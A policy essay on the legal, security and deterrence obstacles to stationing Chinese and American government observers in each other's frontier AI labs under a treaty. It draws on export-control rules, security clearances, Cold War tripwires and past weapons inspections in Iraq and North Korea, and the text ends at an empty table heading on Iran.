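British scientists entered Los Alamos under an agreement between two leaders, and a law later shut them out. A rival state's observers at an AI lab would face legal barriers from the start. If Washington and Beijing agreed to place a Chinese government engineer in an American lab as a resident observer, the engineer would need a visa, possibly an export licence, the company's approval and, for the work that may worry China most, a security clearance. A single official could remove some of these barriers, but removing others would require Congress to act.

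### Visa and export licence

The observer would probably travel on an official visa, which the State Department issues to foreign governments' staff. Immigration law bars anyone a consular officer has reason to believe is coming to spy or evade export controls. The president can also suspend the entry of groups of foreigners, and in 2020 Donald Trump used this power to keep out Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to China's military. Many of the engineers best able to judge a training run would come from the same universities as those students and researchers. But if both governments wanted the observer there, the visa would be the easiest barrier to remove, as it was for the Soviet missile inspectors in Utah.

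Under the deemed export rule in the Export Administration Regulations, anyone who releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's country. The Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. § 734.13* extends this to source code, which programmers read and write, but not to object code, the version a computer runs. A conversation or a look at a screen can count as a release if it reveals the technology. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*, the rule does not apply to permanent residents or to people with protected status, such as refugees. A Chinese citizen with a green card could therefore work on a lab's most secret methods while a foreign observer needed a licence to read about them.

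Published research is exempt, and so are the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. According to a note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's text, a result can fall under the regulations again once a company decides to keep it to itself. An observer could read all of a lab's published papers without a licence, but would be there mainly to check the work that the lab doesn't publish. *AI 2040* proposes total research transparency, which would remove much of this barrier by making the methods public.

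Technology that falls under the regulations does not always need a licence. The requirement depends largely on whether the technology is on the Commerce Department's control list, and model weights were on it only briefly. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips and the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce should have submitted to Congress its decision not to enforce it.

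The Commerce Department finally withdrew the rule on 19 November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this removed the control list entry for model weights. The new rule also tightened controls on chips, including those in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use over the internet. An observer may now need no licence under the control list to examine an American model's weights.

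#### A letter in June

Commerce can also impose a licence requirement on one company by writing to it. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern behind the order, but Anthropic understood it to be a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers to comply.

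The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a customer who sends a prompt and gets an answer receives no controlled technology, because the customer never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The essay makes an exception for employees who use the weights directly, and an observer who read code and examined models would be in a similar position. Commerce had also cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries including China. That rule was a poor fit for Anthropic's ordinary customers, but it would probably cover an observer whose reports went to Chinese military intelligence.

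Two weeks later, Commerce let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter, which mentions deemed exports. The remaining restrictions ended on 30 June, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). An observer without access for 18 days could miss an entire training run at the limit set in MIRI's draft treaty.

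The administration may well use this power again. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that export controls could keep AI labs in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). The government's newer framework for AI models is not public, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes American unpredictability as a barrier to international cooperation on AI. The Chinese government would have reason to agree if it were deciding whether to rely on observers.

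### Company vetting and security clearance

A lab's own security staff would normally turn the observer away, because they look for ties to a foreign government and the observer would be working for one. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that American labs can protect national security and still recruit the world's best researchers if they vet people according to risk. With an observer, the company would mainly need to know whether the Chinese government had described the person's career accurately, and it would need the FBI's help to find out. The US government took the sending state's word about Klaus Fuchs, and it should not simply do so again. The company could also ask for a secrecy agreement, but an observer with diplomatic immunity would have little to fear from a lawsuit.

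Classified work would be much harder to open to foreign observers. A 1995 executive order normally limits US security clearances to American citizens. The government wants people who are loyal to the United States and whom a foreign government can't easily pressure. Investigators also need to check each person's past by talking to former neighbours and employers and searching police and financial records, which they could not do reliably in China.

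The main exception is the Limited Access Authorization, which lets a non-citizen with a rare and urgently needed skill see particular classified information for a government contract. It goes no higher than Secret, the middle of the three main levels, and covers only information that the United States could release to that person's country. Allied officials can also receive classified information under agreements between their governments and the United States. Neither route would help a Chinese observer much, because the United States shares almost no classified information with China.

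An American company with a site cleared for classified work normally has to write a technology control plan if foreign nationals work there. The plan keeps them out of classified rooms by setting out where they may go and what they may see. The same kind of plan could set an observer's access to a lab, but the observer would then not see what the military was doing with the lab's models.

### From the 1999 scare to a ban

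The Energy Department's laboratories have stricter rules. In 1999 a congressional committee reported that China had stolen design information about American nuclear warheads. Los Alamos had just dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist whom investigators suspected of spying. Lee spent nine months in solitary confinement before the case largely collapsed and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified data. In autumn 1999, Congress temporarily halted most visits to the national laboratories by citizens of countries on a sensitive list and required background checks afterwards, though these limits would not have affected Lee, who was an American citizen.

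The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on Access to National Security Laboratories by Foreign Visitors* still requires a background check before a citizen or agent of a listed country enters the non-public parts of a weapons laboratory. The FBI and the Director of National Intelligence supply the information for the check, according to the statute's definitions on CustomsMobile.

In 2024 Congress used the defence act for fiscal 2025 to bar citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from non-public areas of the weapons laboratories, starting on 15 April 2025 (Ambrose, 2024, *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*). The Biden administration had objected that the laboratories already screened visitors for threats, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors* (2024). The Department of Energy's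 *DOE O 142.3C* (2026) calls the ban an "absolute prohibition", which officials must apply before they consider a request. Under the present law, the Russian laboratory directors who visited Los Alamos and Livermore in 1992 would have to stay in the public areas.

The defence act for fiscal 2026 added limits on people from the same four countries at the Energy Department's sites, with some exceptions, according to The Washington Times (2025). Many Chinese scientists still come to the department's other laboratories, which do open research. Chinese nationals made about 1,900 short visits in fiscal 2025, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Lee (2026). Berkeley Lab tells staff to allow 60 days for the department to approve a visitor from a sensitive country. A treaty that let observers rotate every few weeks would need faster approval.

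Some members of Congress want to go further. In January 2026 eleven senators asked the energy secretary to ban Chinese citizens from all the national laboratories. They argued that vetting cannot work, because Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services, according to New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026). The GATE Act, a bill announced in August, would bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all 17 laboratories unless the Energy Department and the FBI cleared them, according to the Office of Rep. Pat Harrigan (2026). The bill exempts permanent residents, as the deemed export rule does.

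These laws don't apply to the offices of OpenAI or Anthropic. They would matter if the government moved frontier research into its own laboratories, where the Energy Department already runs a large AI programme called the Genesis Mission. China would have more to fear from a state project than from a private company. Its observers would then be restricted by an act of Congress as well as by the company's security staff.

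The United States wrote a similar exclusion into its agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. As a recognised nuclear power, it did not have to accept inspections, but it offered them in an agreement that took effect in 1980, except at sites with direct national security significance. A second agreement, in force since 2009, lets the United States refuse any access that would reveal activities of such significance or information about them. The US government decides for itself when the exclusion applies. This is workable because the inspections are not meant to stop the United States from making bombs. A similar clause in an AI treaty would let the leading state keep observers out of the projects the treaty was meant to cover.

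### An American observer in China

An American at a Chinese lab would face similar rules and a greater personal risk. China's revised counter-espionage law, in force since July 2023, covers documents and data "related to national security and interests" as well as formal state secrets. The law does not define those interests, so an observer could not be sure which training records were safe to copy. Officers can search a suspect's devices and stop them from leaving the country. The observer would need immunity written into the treaty, as the missile inspectors at Votkinsk had.

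China has its own version of the deemed export rule. Its 2020 export control law covers controlled items that a Chinese company or citizen provides to a foreigner, even if nothing crosses a border. China also keeps a list of technologies that need permission for export, and in 2020 it added the kind of algorithm TikTok uses to recommend videos. A Chinese lab that explained its training methods to an American without government approval could be breaking several laws.

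The Chinese government also limits its own researchers' movements. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that some employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had to hand in their passports. If Chinese researchers seldom go abroad, a resident observer in Hangzhou might be one of the few Americans who could meet them regularly. But researchers whose employer holds their passports are unlikely to speak freely to a foreign official.

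An American observer would find fewer valuable commercial secrets in a typical Chinese lab than a Chinese observer would find in San Francisco. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026) that American companies are racing to build the most capable systems, while Chinese ones aim for the widest use and give away models that are good enough for many purposes. Anyone can already download the weights of those models. The American observer would still learn a lot about compliance, because outsiders can learn little from a published model about what a lab is training next.

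### What observers could do besides observe

Any security service would assume that some of the observers were intelligence officers. American intelligence used UN inspections in Iraq for its own spying, so Washington would expect Beijing to do the same with observers. Even an honest observer would go home knowing a great deal, and could not easily refuse to answer questions from their own country's intelligence service.

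An observer who spends a year in a lab learns which employees are short of money, who feels passed over for promotion and who has parents in Shanghai. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes how Chinese security services put pressure on people abroad through their relatives at home. According to its sources, this starts with obstacles to the relatives' healthcare or careers and can end in imprisonment. The observer would only need to supply a list of names, without recruiting anyone in person.

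Observers could also plant devices. Harris and Harris worry about laser microphones that pick up conversations from outside a building, but an observer could leave an ordinary microphone under a table. Searches at the gate would help, and the United States and the Soviet Union both used them at the nuclear test sites in 1988. But a host that searched observers' equipment thoroughly would probably learn what they had been checking.

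Observers might learn most about a lab's defences by reading its internal records. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about a weakness that would have let any employee copy model weights without detection. The company's testers had logged it in internal documents and on Slack, but it reportedly went unfixed for months. Inspectors under Whole-Lab Inspection would come across entries like this and could pass them to hackers at home.

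The last danger is that an observer could pass on the laboratory's secret methods. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single idea could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. In their report's hypothetical example, a model that would cost $10 billion to build with published methods would cost $1 billion with a stolen one. The host could not prevent this even by watching the observer constantly, because understanding the work is part of the observer's job.

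Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, wrote their report to advocate a highly secure American superintelligence project that would beat China. They drew on more than 100 interviews, largely with people they do not name, and blacked out many passages. Readers cannot check the claim that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab, or the story of Chinese students at Berkeley who panicked during a power cut because they could not check in with their government as required. The more general points, that methods are easy to carry and that labs have put speed before security, do not depend on these claims.

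### Would the rival learn it anyway?

Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal these secrets, so observers would change little. Harris and Harris nearly agree. They think the US government should assume that China knows every algorithmic secret in American labs, although they have no specific information about which Chinese companies have received them.

There is good evidence of some theft. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking files about the company's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese technology firms. Lohn adds that Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, and that Google's parent company, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused China of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The accusation also suggests that the thefts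 have limits, because a company with the original weights would have much less reason to copy the model by asking it millions of questions.

Lohn told the commission that Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind the American leaders, and that China could not try Anthropic's Mythos model and would have to steal it to find out what it could do. His testimony to Congress suggests that China does not already have everything the American labs have. The six-month gap does not show how much theft there has been, since Chinese labs also read American papers and invent their own methods. Harris and Harris themselves credit DeepSeek with three techniques that together made its training more than ten times as efficient, and DeepSeek published them.

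Delay matters a lot when the lead is this short. Suppose a new American method usually takes six months to reach Chinese labs, by whatever route. If an observer understood it in the first week and reported it that evening, the United States would lose its advantage in methods but keep its advantage in chips. A spy might do the same, but the rival could not count on having one in the right team. Some past leaks are also a poor reason to let a rival read the list of the lab's unfixed security weaknesses.

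#### The foreigners already inside

Another version of the reply is that American labs already employ many foreigners. A senior researcher at one leading lab told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of frontier researchers were born abroad and that a fairly high share were Chinese nationals. If hundreds of Chinese citizens already work on the models, ten more may seem unimportant.

An employee from China usually has a career, a home and perhaps a family in the United States and does not report to a ministry, whereas an observer would have a duty to report to one. American law partly reflects this difference by exempting permanent residents from the deemed export rule, wherever they were born. The exemption may be too generous to some residents, whom Chinese intelligence services can still threaten through relatives, but it makes more sense than treating everyone born in China as a potential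 agent.

Critics of exclusion argue that the leading state needs foreign talent. Lohn urges Congress to admit more foreign students and make the country more welcoming, and says American policies that repelled foreign talent have helped China's recruitment. Paul Dabbar, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, however, has recommended banning Chinese nationals from the national laboratories, with case-by-case exceptions, as Han reported in the South China Morning Post. Harris and Harris, despite their alarm, acknowledge that the labs would lose some of their most capable staff under strict vetting, and they would expand Limited Access Authorizations so that top foreign researchers could take part in the national project.

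The critics have the better case on hiring. A Chinese researcher who loses a job in California takes home years of experience, as the British did after 1946, and probably goes to work for a competitor. But this argument gives little support for admitting observers. The labs accept the risk from foreign researchers because those researchers help build the models, which an observer wouldn't do. Admitting an observer would benefit the whole country by lowering the risk of war, but the company would suffer most of the harm from a leak.

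### What a treaty would have to change

Most of the American barriers are rules that the executive branch made and can waive. The ban at the weapons laboratories is an act of Congress, so a president could not remove it by a simple agreement with China. A treaty could override it if two-thirds of the Senate approved and the treaty's terms applied directly as domestic law. Congress could also amend the ban by an ordinary majority in both houses.

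| Barrier | Who could remove it | Who could restore it |
|---|---|---|
| US visa | State Department | State Department or the president |
| Deemed export controls | Commerce Department, with a licence or a general exception | Commerce Department, by a letter to the company |
| Company's refusal | The company, or Congress by law | The company, unless a law or contract prevents it |
| Citizenship rule for clearances | The president | The president |
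| Ban at the weapons laboratories | Congress, or a treaty with Senate approval | Congress |
| China's secrecy and export laws | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | The same bodies, or officials who enforce the laws more strictly |

The barriers that are easiest to remove are also the easiest to restore. If a company had admitted observers under a Commerce Department licence, the department could send a letter forcing it to lock them out the same day. To prevent this, Congress could write the observers' access into law and forbid the department to suspend it without notice and a stated reason. The department would presumably want a national security exception, like the one that lets the president refuse a chemical inspection, and an administration could use that exception almost whenever it liked.

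A statute would give a rival more security than a licence, but a later Congress could repeal it, and a president might disregard it even without a repeal. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' notice before any decision to leave the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed planes over each other's territory to photograph military sites. The Trump administration announced in May 2020, without giving that notice, that the United States would withdraw. Its lawyers concluded that the requirement was unconstitutional, and the United States left the treaty in November.

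## Allied garrisons in West Berlin and the logic of tripwires and hostages

If the law cannot guarantee foreign observers' continued access, their government can try to deter the host state from expelling them. The usual model is West Berlin, where small American, British and French garrisons stayed throughout the Cold War although they could not have held the city. It was surrounded by communist East Germany, more than 100 miles by road from the West German border. In 1948 General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, saw "no practicability" in maintaining the position but thought it had become "a symbol of the American intent" (quoted in AICGS's *Alliance Relations and Berlin*, 2021).

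In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling asks what 7,000 American troops could do against the Soviet army and answers, "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would make it very hard for the American government to stay out of the war that followed.

A tripwire like this works only if the other side can see it, crossing it hurts the country that laid it, the injury makes that country likely to respond, and the other side, before acting, expects that response.

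The garrison was visible. It trained in a large city park, and the East Germans built a tower to get a better view, which pleased the Americans. An attack would have killed thousands of soldiers. Schelling thought the United States would have to respond, because if it backed down in Berlin, the Soviet Union would stop believing its threats elsewhere. American leaders also worked to keep the Soviets convinced that the United States would respond. In August 1961 President Kennedy sent another battle group to the city, although his military advisers objected that it would add little to the garrison's strength. According to Carter, in *The U.S. Military Response to the 1960–1962 Berlin Crisis*, Kennedy did it for political and psychological reasons.

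The garrison did not deter every move in Berlin. A few days earlier, East Germany had begun to wall off West Berlin to stop its own people from leaving. Officers in the garrison drew up a plan to bulldoze the barriers, but their commander pointed out that these stood a metre or two inside East Germany, so American troops would have had to cross the border and become the aggressors. American planners had prepared for threats to Allied staff and their access, but had not foreseen a barrier against East Germans. Schelling explains that the Allies had a precise commitment to West Berlin and only a vague one to the city as a whole. An opponent knows that a government will be tempted to use a loophole in its commitments.

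The Allies were much stricter about their own right of entry. In October 1961 East German guards stopped Edwin Lightner, a senior American official, because he would show his papers only to a Soviet officer. The Americans sent tanks and infantry to the checkpoint, and armed military police escorted him through. They responded so forcefully to a request for identification because an ally that accepted one small restriction could expect another.

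### Do tripwires deter anyone?

Berlin is weaker evidence that tripwires deter attacks than it looks. *The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast 2021) reports that Soviet and East German leaders did not discuss invading West Berlin in their internal deliberations, even as a contingency. The garrison therefore did not stop a planned attack, although it may be one reason why nobody planned one.

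Reiter and Poast think small forces fail to deter attacks for two reasons. First, governments do not always avenge their dead. The United States withdrew its peacekeepers after losing troops in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993. In 1941, German attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 people without bringing the country into the war. Second, an attacker may expect a response but go ahead anyway if it can win before the response arrives and will then be hard to dislodge.

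Korea is Reiter and Poast's best example. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there, was told there might be 20,000, and declined. By September, North Korea estimated the number at 500 to 2,400. In April 1950, after Kim promised victory within days, Stalin agreed to the invasion and insisted that the Americans "should not have time to come to their senses." The United States did go to war when the North invaded that June, but Stalin had expected the fighting to be over first. Much else changed in Asia between Stalin's two decisions, and Reiter and Poast do not claim that the American withdrawal alone caused the invasion.

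They make a similar argument about 1914. German generals assumed that Britain would fight if they invaded Belgium, but expected its army to arrive too late to matter. A small British force in Belgium would therefore not have deterred them, but one large enough to delay the advance might have. This argument is hypothetical, since Britain had no troops in Belgium at the time.

#### What the surveys found

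Musgrave and Ward tested whether the public would demand a response. In a 2018 article for Good Authority about American troops in South Korea, they describe an experiment in which 1,200 people recruited online each read five pairs of scenarios where one country attacked another. They randomly varied 15 features of the scenarios and measured how each affected support for American intervention.

| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Change in support, in percentage points |
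|---|---|---|
| A few thousand US troops in the victim's country | None | About +3 |
| Tens of thousands of US troops there | None | About +3 |
| An alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | About +5 |
| Intervention will probably fail | Almost certain success | About −15 |
| More than 10,000 US casualties expected | Several hundred | About −17 |

The troops in these scenarios were nearby but had not been attacked, so the experiment left out the deaths on which Schelling's argument depends. Musgrave and Ward added attacks in two later experiments, reported in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021). Support for escalation rose only modestly, and the pattern fitted a desire for revenge better than concern for the country's reputation.

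Soldiers' deaths can also increase public demand for withdrawal, as *Losing on the Home Front* found using 26,776 survey responses from nine countries with troops in Afghanistan. The paper used the timing of the interviews to isolate the effect of the deaths. These countries were already in a long war, so the finding is better evidence about leaving a war than about entering one.

Slack (2018), in *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, is more favourable to tripwires. He argues that they deter conventional war if killing the troops would inflame nationalism in the country that sent them, and if that country can then send enough reinforcements. He cites Cyprus as a tripwire that failed because the defender could not send enough. He disagrees with Reiter and Poast about how reliably deaths bring a response, but all three agree that the response must be strong enough to spoil the attacker's plan.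 Slack also warns that a determined attacker will look for ways to avoid tripping the wire, as East Germany did with the Wall.

### A tripwire without casualties

An observer in an AI lab would be a much weaker tripwire than a soldier in Berlin. Expelling an observer would kill no one, and if attacks on troops raise support for escalation only modestly, an expulsion would presumably raise it even less. The expulsion might still warn the rival, but any response would have to depend on a threat the rival had made beforehand.

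The mildest threat is to expel the host's observers in return. If American observers worked in Chinese labs, China could send them home the day its own observers were locked out of American ones. The threat is credible because China would lose little by carrying it out. But it would be a weak deterrent to a leading state on the verge of a decisive advantage, which would have little need for observers abroad.

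Sanctions could hurt more. China refines most of the world's rare earth metals, which are used in motors, missiles and electronics, and could stop selling them to the United States. But sanctions take time to work, and a country with a year's supply in storage might finish a forbidden training run before it felt them.

Sabotage, such as a cyberattack on the lab's data centre, could be fast enough, but it is the most dangerous choice because the United States might treat it as an act of war. China also could not be sure it would work, since the lab's security staff would be looking for the weaknesses the attack relied on.

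Deterrence depends on the size of a threat as well as the chance that the rival will carry it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking the agreement is worth 50 to the leader and that sanctions would do it 80 in damage. The leader will keep the agreement only if it thinks the chance of sanctions is above 62.5% (50 ÷ 80). If a breakout is quick enough to halve the damage to 40, even certain sanctions will not deter the leader.

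This was the problem in Korea, where the attacker's plan depended on speed. Reiter and Poast recommend sending enough troops to slow the attacker down. A dozen observers cannot slow down a lab, but other terms of an agreement could. The two governments might require companies to keep their chips in separate groups that would take weeks to connect, giving the rival time to respond if its observers were expelled.

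#### Making the response believable

A rival can also make its response more likely by leaving itself less choice. Schelling mentions a Swiss order of April 1940 that told every soldier the country would resist an attack and that any instruction to the contrary was enemy propaganda. China could pass a law that automatically stops rare earth exports if its observers lose access.

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that governments avoid binding themselves like this. They want to be able to back out, because being dragged into the wrong war would do so much harm. His argument is about threats of war, but a government would have some of the same reasons to avoid automatic sanctions, which would damage its own exporters and might start a wider conflict.

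Setting off a tripwire by accident is a particular danger with AI labs. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic would have shut Chinese observers out of two models for a reason unrelated to a breakout, and an automatic export ban would still have punished the United States. A law could allow a few days for explanations before the ban took effect, but a host that was cheating would use those days to keep cheating.

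It would also be harder to tell when a host had crossed the tripwire. West Berlin had a border, but an observer's access would depend on a list of rooms, code repositories and meetings, all of which the lab would keep changing. A host could close one repository for maintenance and later move a research team to another floor. The Allies resisted every small restriction in Berlin, but a government couldn't use tanks to enforce access to a lab. The agreement would have to name the access that mattered most and set a deadline for restoring it, perhaps 48 hours. The host could still build a new lab just outside the area that the observers had a right to enter, much as East Germany built the Wall on its own side of the border.

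The people who control observers' access to the laboratories must know about the threat too. Kennedy and Khrushchev argued about Berlin face to face, and either could have stopped his own side from attacking. In a company, a security manager might suspend an observer over a missing laptop without knowing that this could start a trade war. It would be safer if only a senior government official could approve an exclusion.

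### Which side gives the hostages

Reiter describes tripwire troops as "human hostages", and governments used hostages to secure promises long before the Cold War. During the Peloponnesian Wars, in the fifth century BCE, Greek states exchanged hostages to back peace agreements. A state that broke its word could expect the other side to kill the hostages it had given. As late as 1748, in the Treaty of Aix-la-Chapelle, Britain promised to return Cape Breton, in what is now Canada, to France, and to send two people of rank to live in France until news of the handover arrived.

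Britain supplied those hostages because France was waiting for Britain to act. In AI, the promise most in doubt is the leader's. Chinese observers in an American lab would be under American control, so their presence would give China a reason to behave well but would not hold the United States to its word. To make its own promise credible, the United States would have to put its own citizens within China's reach, or something else it valued, such as the chips that Patell and Guest suggest keeping abroad.

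A mutual exchange, with American observers in Hangzhou and Chinese observers in San Francisco, would constrain both governments, but probably only weakly. A government that expected a decisive lead in AI would be unlikely to give it up to protect a dozen engineers. Observers with immunity from arrest would also make poor hostages, because the host could only send them home. But few qualified people would take the job without immunity.

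The ancients also used foreign residents as sources of information, which is closer to what observers could do. Delmar's *The Big Fist* quotes an earlier book in which Schelling remarks that the ancients "deliberately exchanged spies to facilitate transmittal of authentic information". A government will believe its own agent more readily than a statement from its rival, whether or not it would go to war over the agent's safety.

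### Observers as a shield

Chinese citizens in an American lab might protect it from a Chinese missile. Before attacking, China would have to accept their deaths or call them home, and the United States would notice if they all left suddenly. The United States would also have a reason not to expel them, because it would lose this protection just when China was most alarmed. But their presence would not stop a cyberattack, which could ruin a training run without hurting anyone in the building.

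Staff of an international body would probably protect a site less well, since an attacker would not be killing its own people. Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in March 2022, and the International Atomic Energy Agency stationed a small team there that September. Shells hit the site in November while the team was there. In April 2024 a drone struck a reactor's dome, and that December another drone badly damaged an agency car on the road to the plant. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other for the attacks.

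The team may have prevented something worse, but this is hard to judge because the danger of a radiation leak already gave both sides a reason for restraint. An attack on a data centre would carry no such danger, and a rival that believed it was about to fall permanently behind might accept the deaths of a few international inspectors.

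## Expelled inspectors in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Expelling foreign observers should alarm the rival government. But governments also shut foreigners out for reasons other than cheating, as Congress did with British bomb scientists in 1946 and Russia did with New START inspectors in 2022. Since 1991, Iraq, North Korea and Iran have ended or cut back international weapons inspections. Of the three, only North Korea has since tested a nuclear bomb.

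### Iraq's false alarm

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, along with missiles that could fly more than 150 kilometres. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. From 1994 UNSCOM kept staff in Baghdad year-round. They monitored factories with cameras, while visiting teams searched for anything Iraq might be hiding.

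Iraq obstructed the searches from the start. In September 1991 its soldiers kept a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not hand back documents about the nuclear programme. On 29 October 1997 Iraq announced that Americans could no longer take part in inspections, and on 13 November it ordered the American inspectors to leave. UNSCOM withdrew almost all its other inspectors too, rather than let Iraq choose them by nationality. Russia negotiated a settlement, and the inspectors, including the Americans, returned within ten days.

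The quarrel resumed in January 1998, when Iraq blocked a team under Scott Ritter, the former Votkinsk inspector, and called him a spy. Iraq stopped new searches in August and nearly all cooperation at the end of October, then gave way in November when American bombers were in the air. On 15 December Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. The next day he pulled the inspectors out on American advice, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. The inspectors left because of the bombing, though people often describe their departure as an expulsion. Iraq then kept them out for nearly four years.

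#### Spying through UNSCOM

Iraq's accusation that the inspectors were spying was partly right. UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so it borrowed experts, equipment and spy-plane photographs. From 1996 its inspectors listened to Iraqi radio traffic to learn how security units moved documents and equipment before a search. The same units guarded Saddam Hussein, so the recordings would have been useful to anyone who wanted to overthrow him.

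In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had taken over much of this eavesdropping. The Washington Post also reported that American intelligence had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed UNSCOM's camera pictures, without telling UNSCOM. The December bombing had hit the security units' buildings as well as suspected weapons sites.

UNSCOM never returned to Iraq. The Security Council replaced it in December 1999 with a body that employed inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments. The new body accepted tips from intelligence services but gave them nothing in return. An AI inspectorate would also be tempted to borrow search tools, because the best ones for searching a lab's records would probably come from American or Chinese companies. A host could reasonably refuse to run a tool built by its rival.

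#### What Iraq was hiding

After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for more than a year. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its secret stock of chemical weapons in 1991, and it found no sign that Iraq had restarted production. Saddam did hope to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, and inspectors who returned in late 2002 found missiles that flew somewhat farther than the rules allowed. Iraq had no revived arsenal to hide, but it had obstructed inspectors for years because it resented the sanctions, feared for Saddam's safety and wanted Iran to think it might still be dangerous.

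The governments that took the loss of inspections as evidence of hidden weapons were therefore wrong, and they had lost the inspectors who could have corrected them. For nearly four years, no inspectors were in Iraq to collect evidence that it was mostly complying, and Western intelligence agencies relied heavily on satellite pictures and defectors, some of whom lied.

### North Korea's real one

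Of the three countries, North Korea came closest to having resident observers, at its Yongbyon nuclear centre. Inspectors first arrived in 1992 and soon found signs of plutonium that North Korea had not declared, according to the IAEA. North Korea refused to let them into two suspected waste sites and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In October 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactor and the plant that could extract plutonium from used fuel. In return, it would receive two modern power reactors and heavy fuel oil. The IAEA kept inspectors at Yongbyon continuously for the next eight years to check the freeze.

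In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. The resident inspectors at Yongbyon monitored a named list of facilities, which did not include the enrichment programme. The international group supplying the oil stopped its deliveries, and on 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it would end the freeze.

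On 21 December 2002, North Korean technicians began to cut the inspectors' seals and disable their cameras. By 24 December they had disrupted the equipment at three facilities, and only two inspectors remained at the site. North Korea ordered them out on 27 December and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. It tested a nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006.

This alarm was real, and governments had evidence beyond the expulsion. North Korea had said that it would restart the reactor, and the inspectors knew how much used fuel was in storage. But the response was slow. According to the IAEA's chronology, its board referred the matter to the Security Council on 12 February, 47 days after the expulsion. The Council discussed it eight weeks later, on 9 April, and expressed "concern". It first imposed economic sanctions on North Korea five days after the test.

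The United States went to war in Iraq over weapons that did not exist, while a more accurate warning from North Korea went largely unanswered. Better observers would not have changed the response to North Korea, because China opposed sanctions, North Korean artillery could devastate Seoul, and the United States was about to invade Iraq.

#### The second expulsion

Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007 under a new agreement. North Korea shut them out for a few days in October 2008 and readmitted them after the United States took the country off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. On 14 April 2009, the day after the Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, the government told the inspectors it was ending all cooperation. They removed their seals, switched off their cameras and left on 16 April.

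North Korea tested a second bomb on 25 May. The expulsion had given less than six weeks' warning, but it revealed little about whether North Korea would become a nuclear power, because the country already was one. The more serious problem was that inspectors could no longer see what was happening at Yongbyon. In November 2010 North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, the former Los Alamos director, a hall there with about 2,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium. It had installed them in a building that the IAEA had monitored until the expulsion.

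### Iran's gradual withdrawal of access

Iran has reduced what inspectors can see in steps over more than five years, usually during a quarrel with Western governments.

| Date | What Iran did | What the inspectors lost |
|---|---|---|
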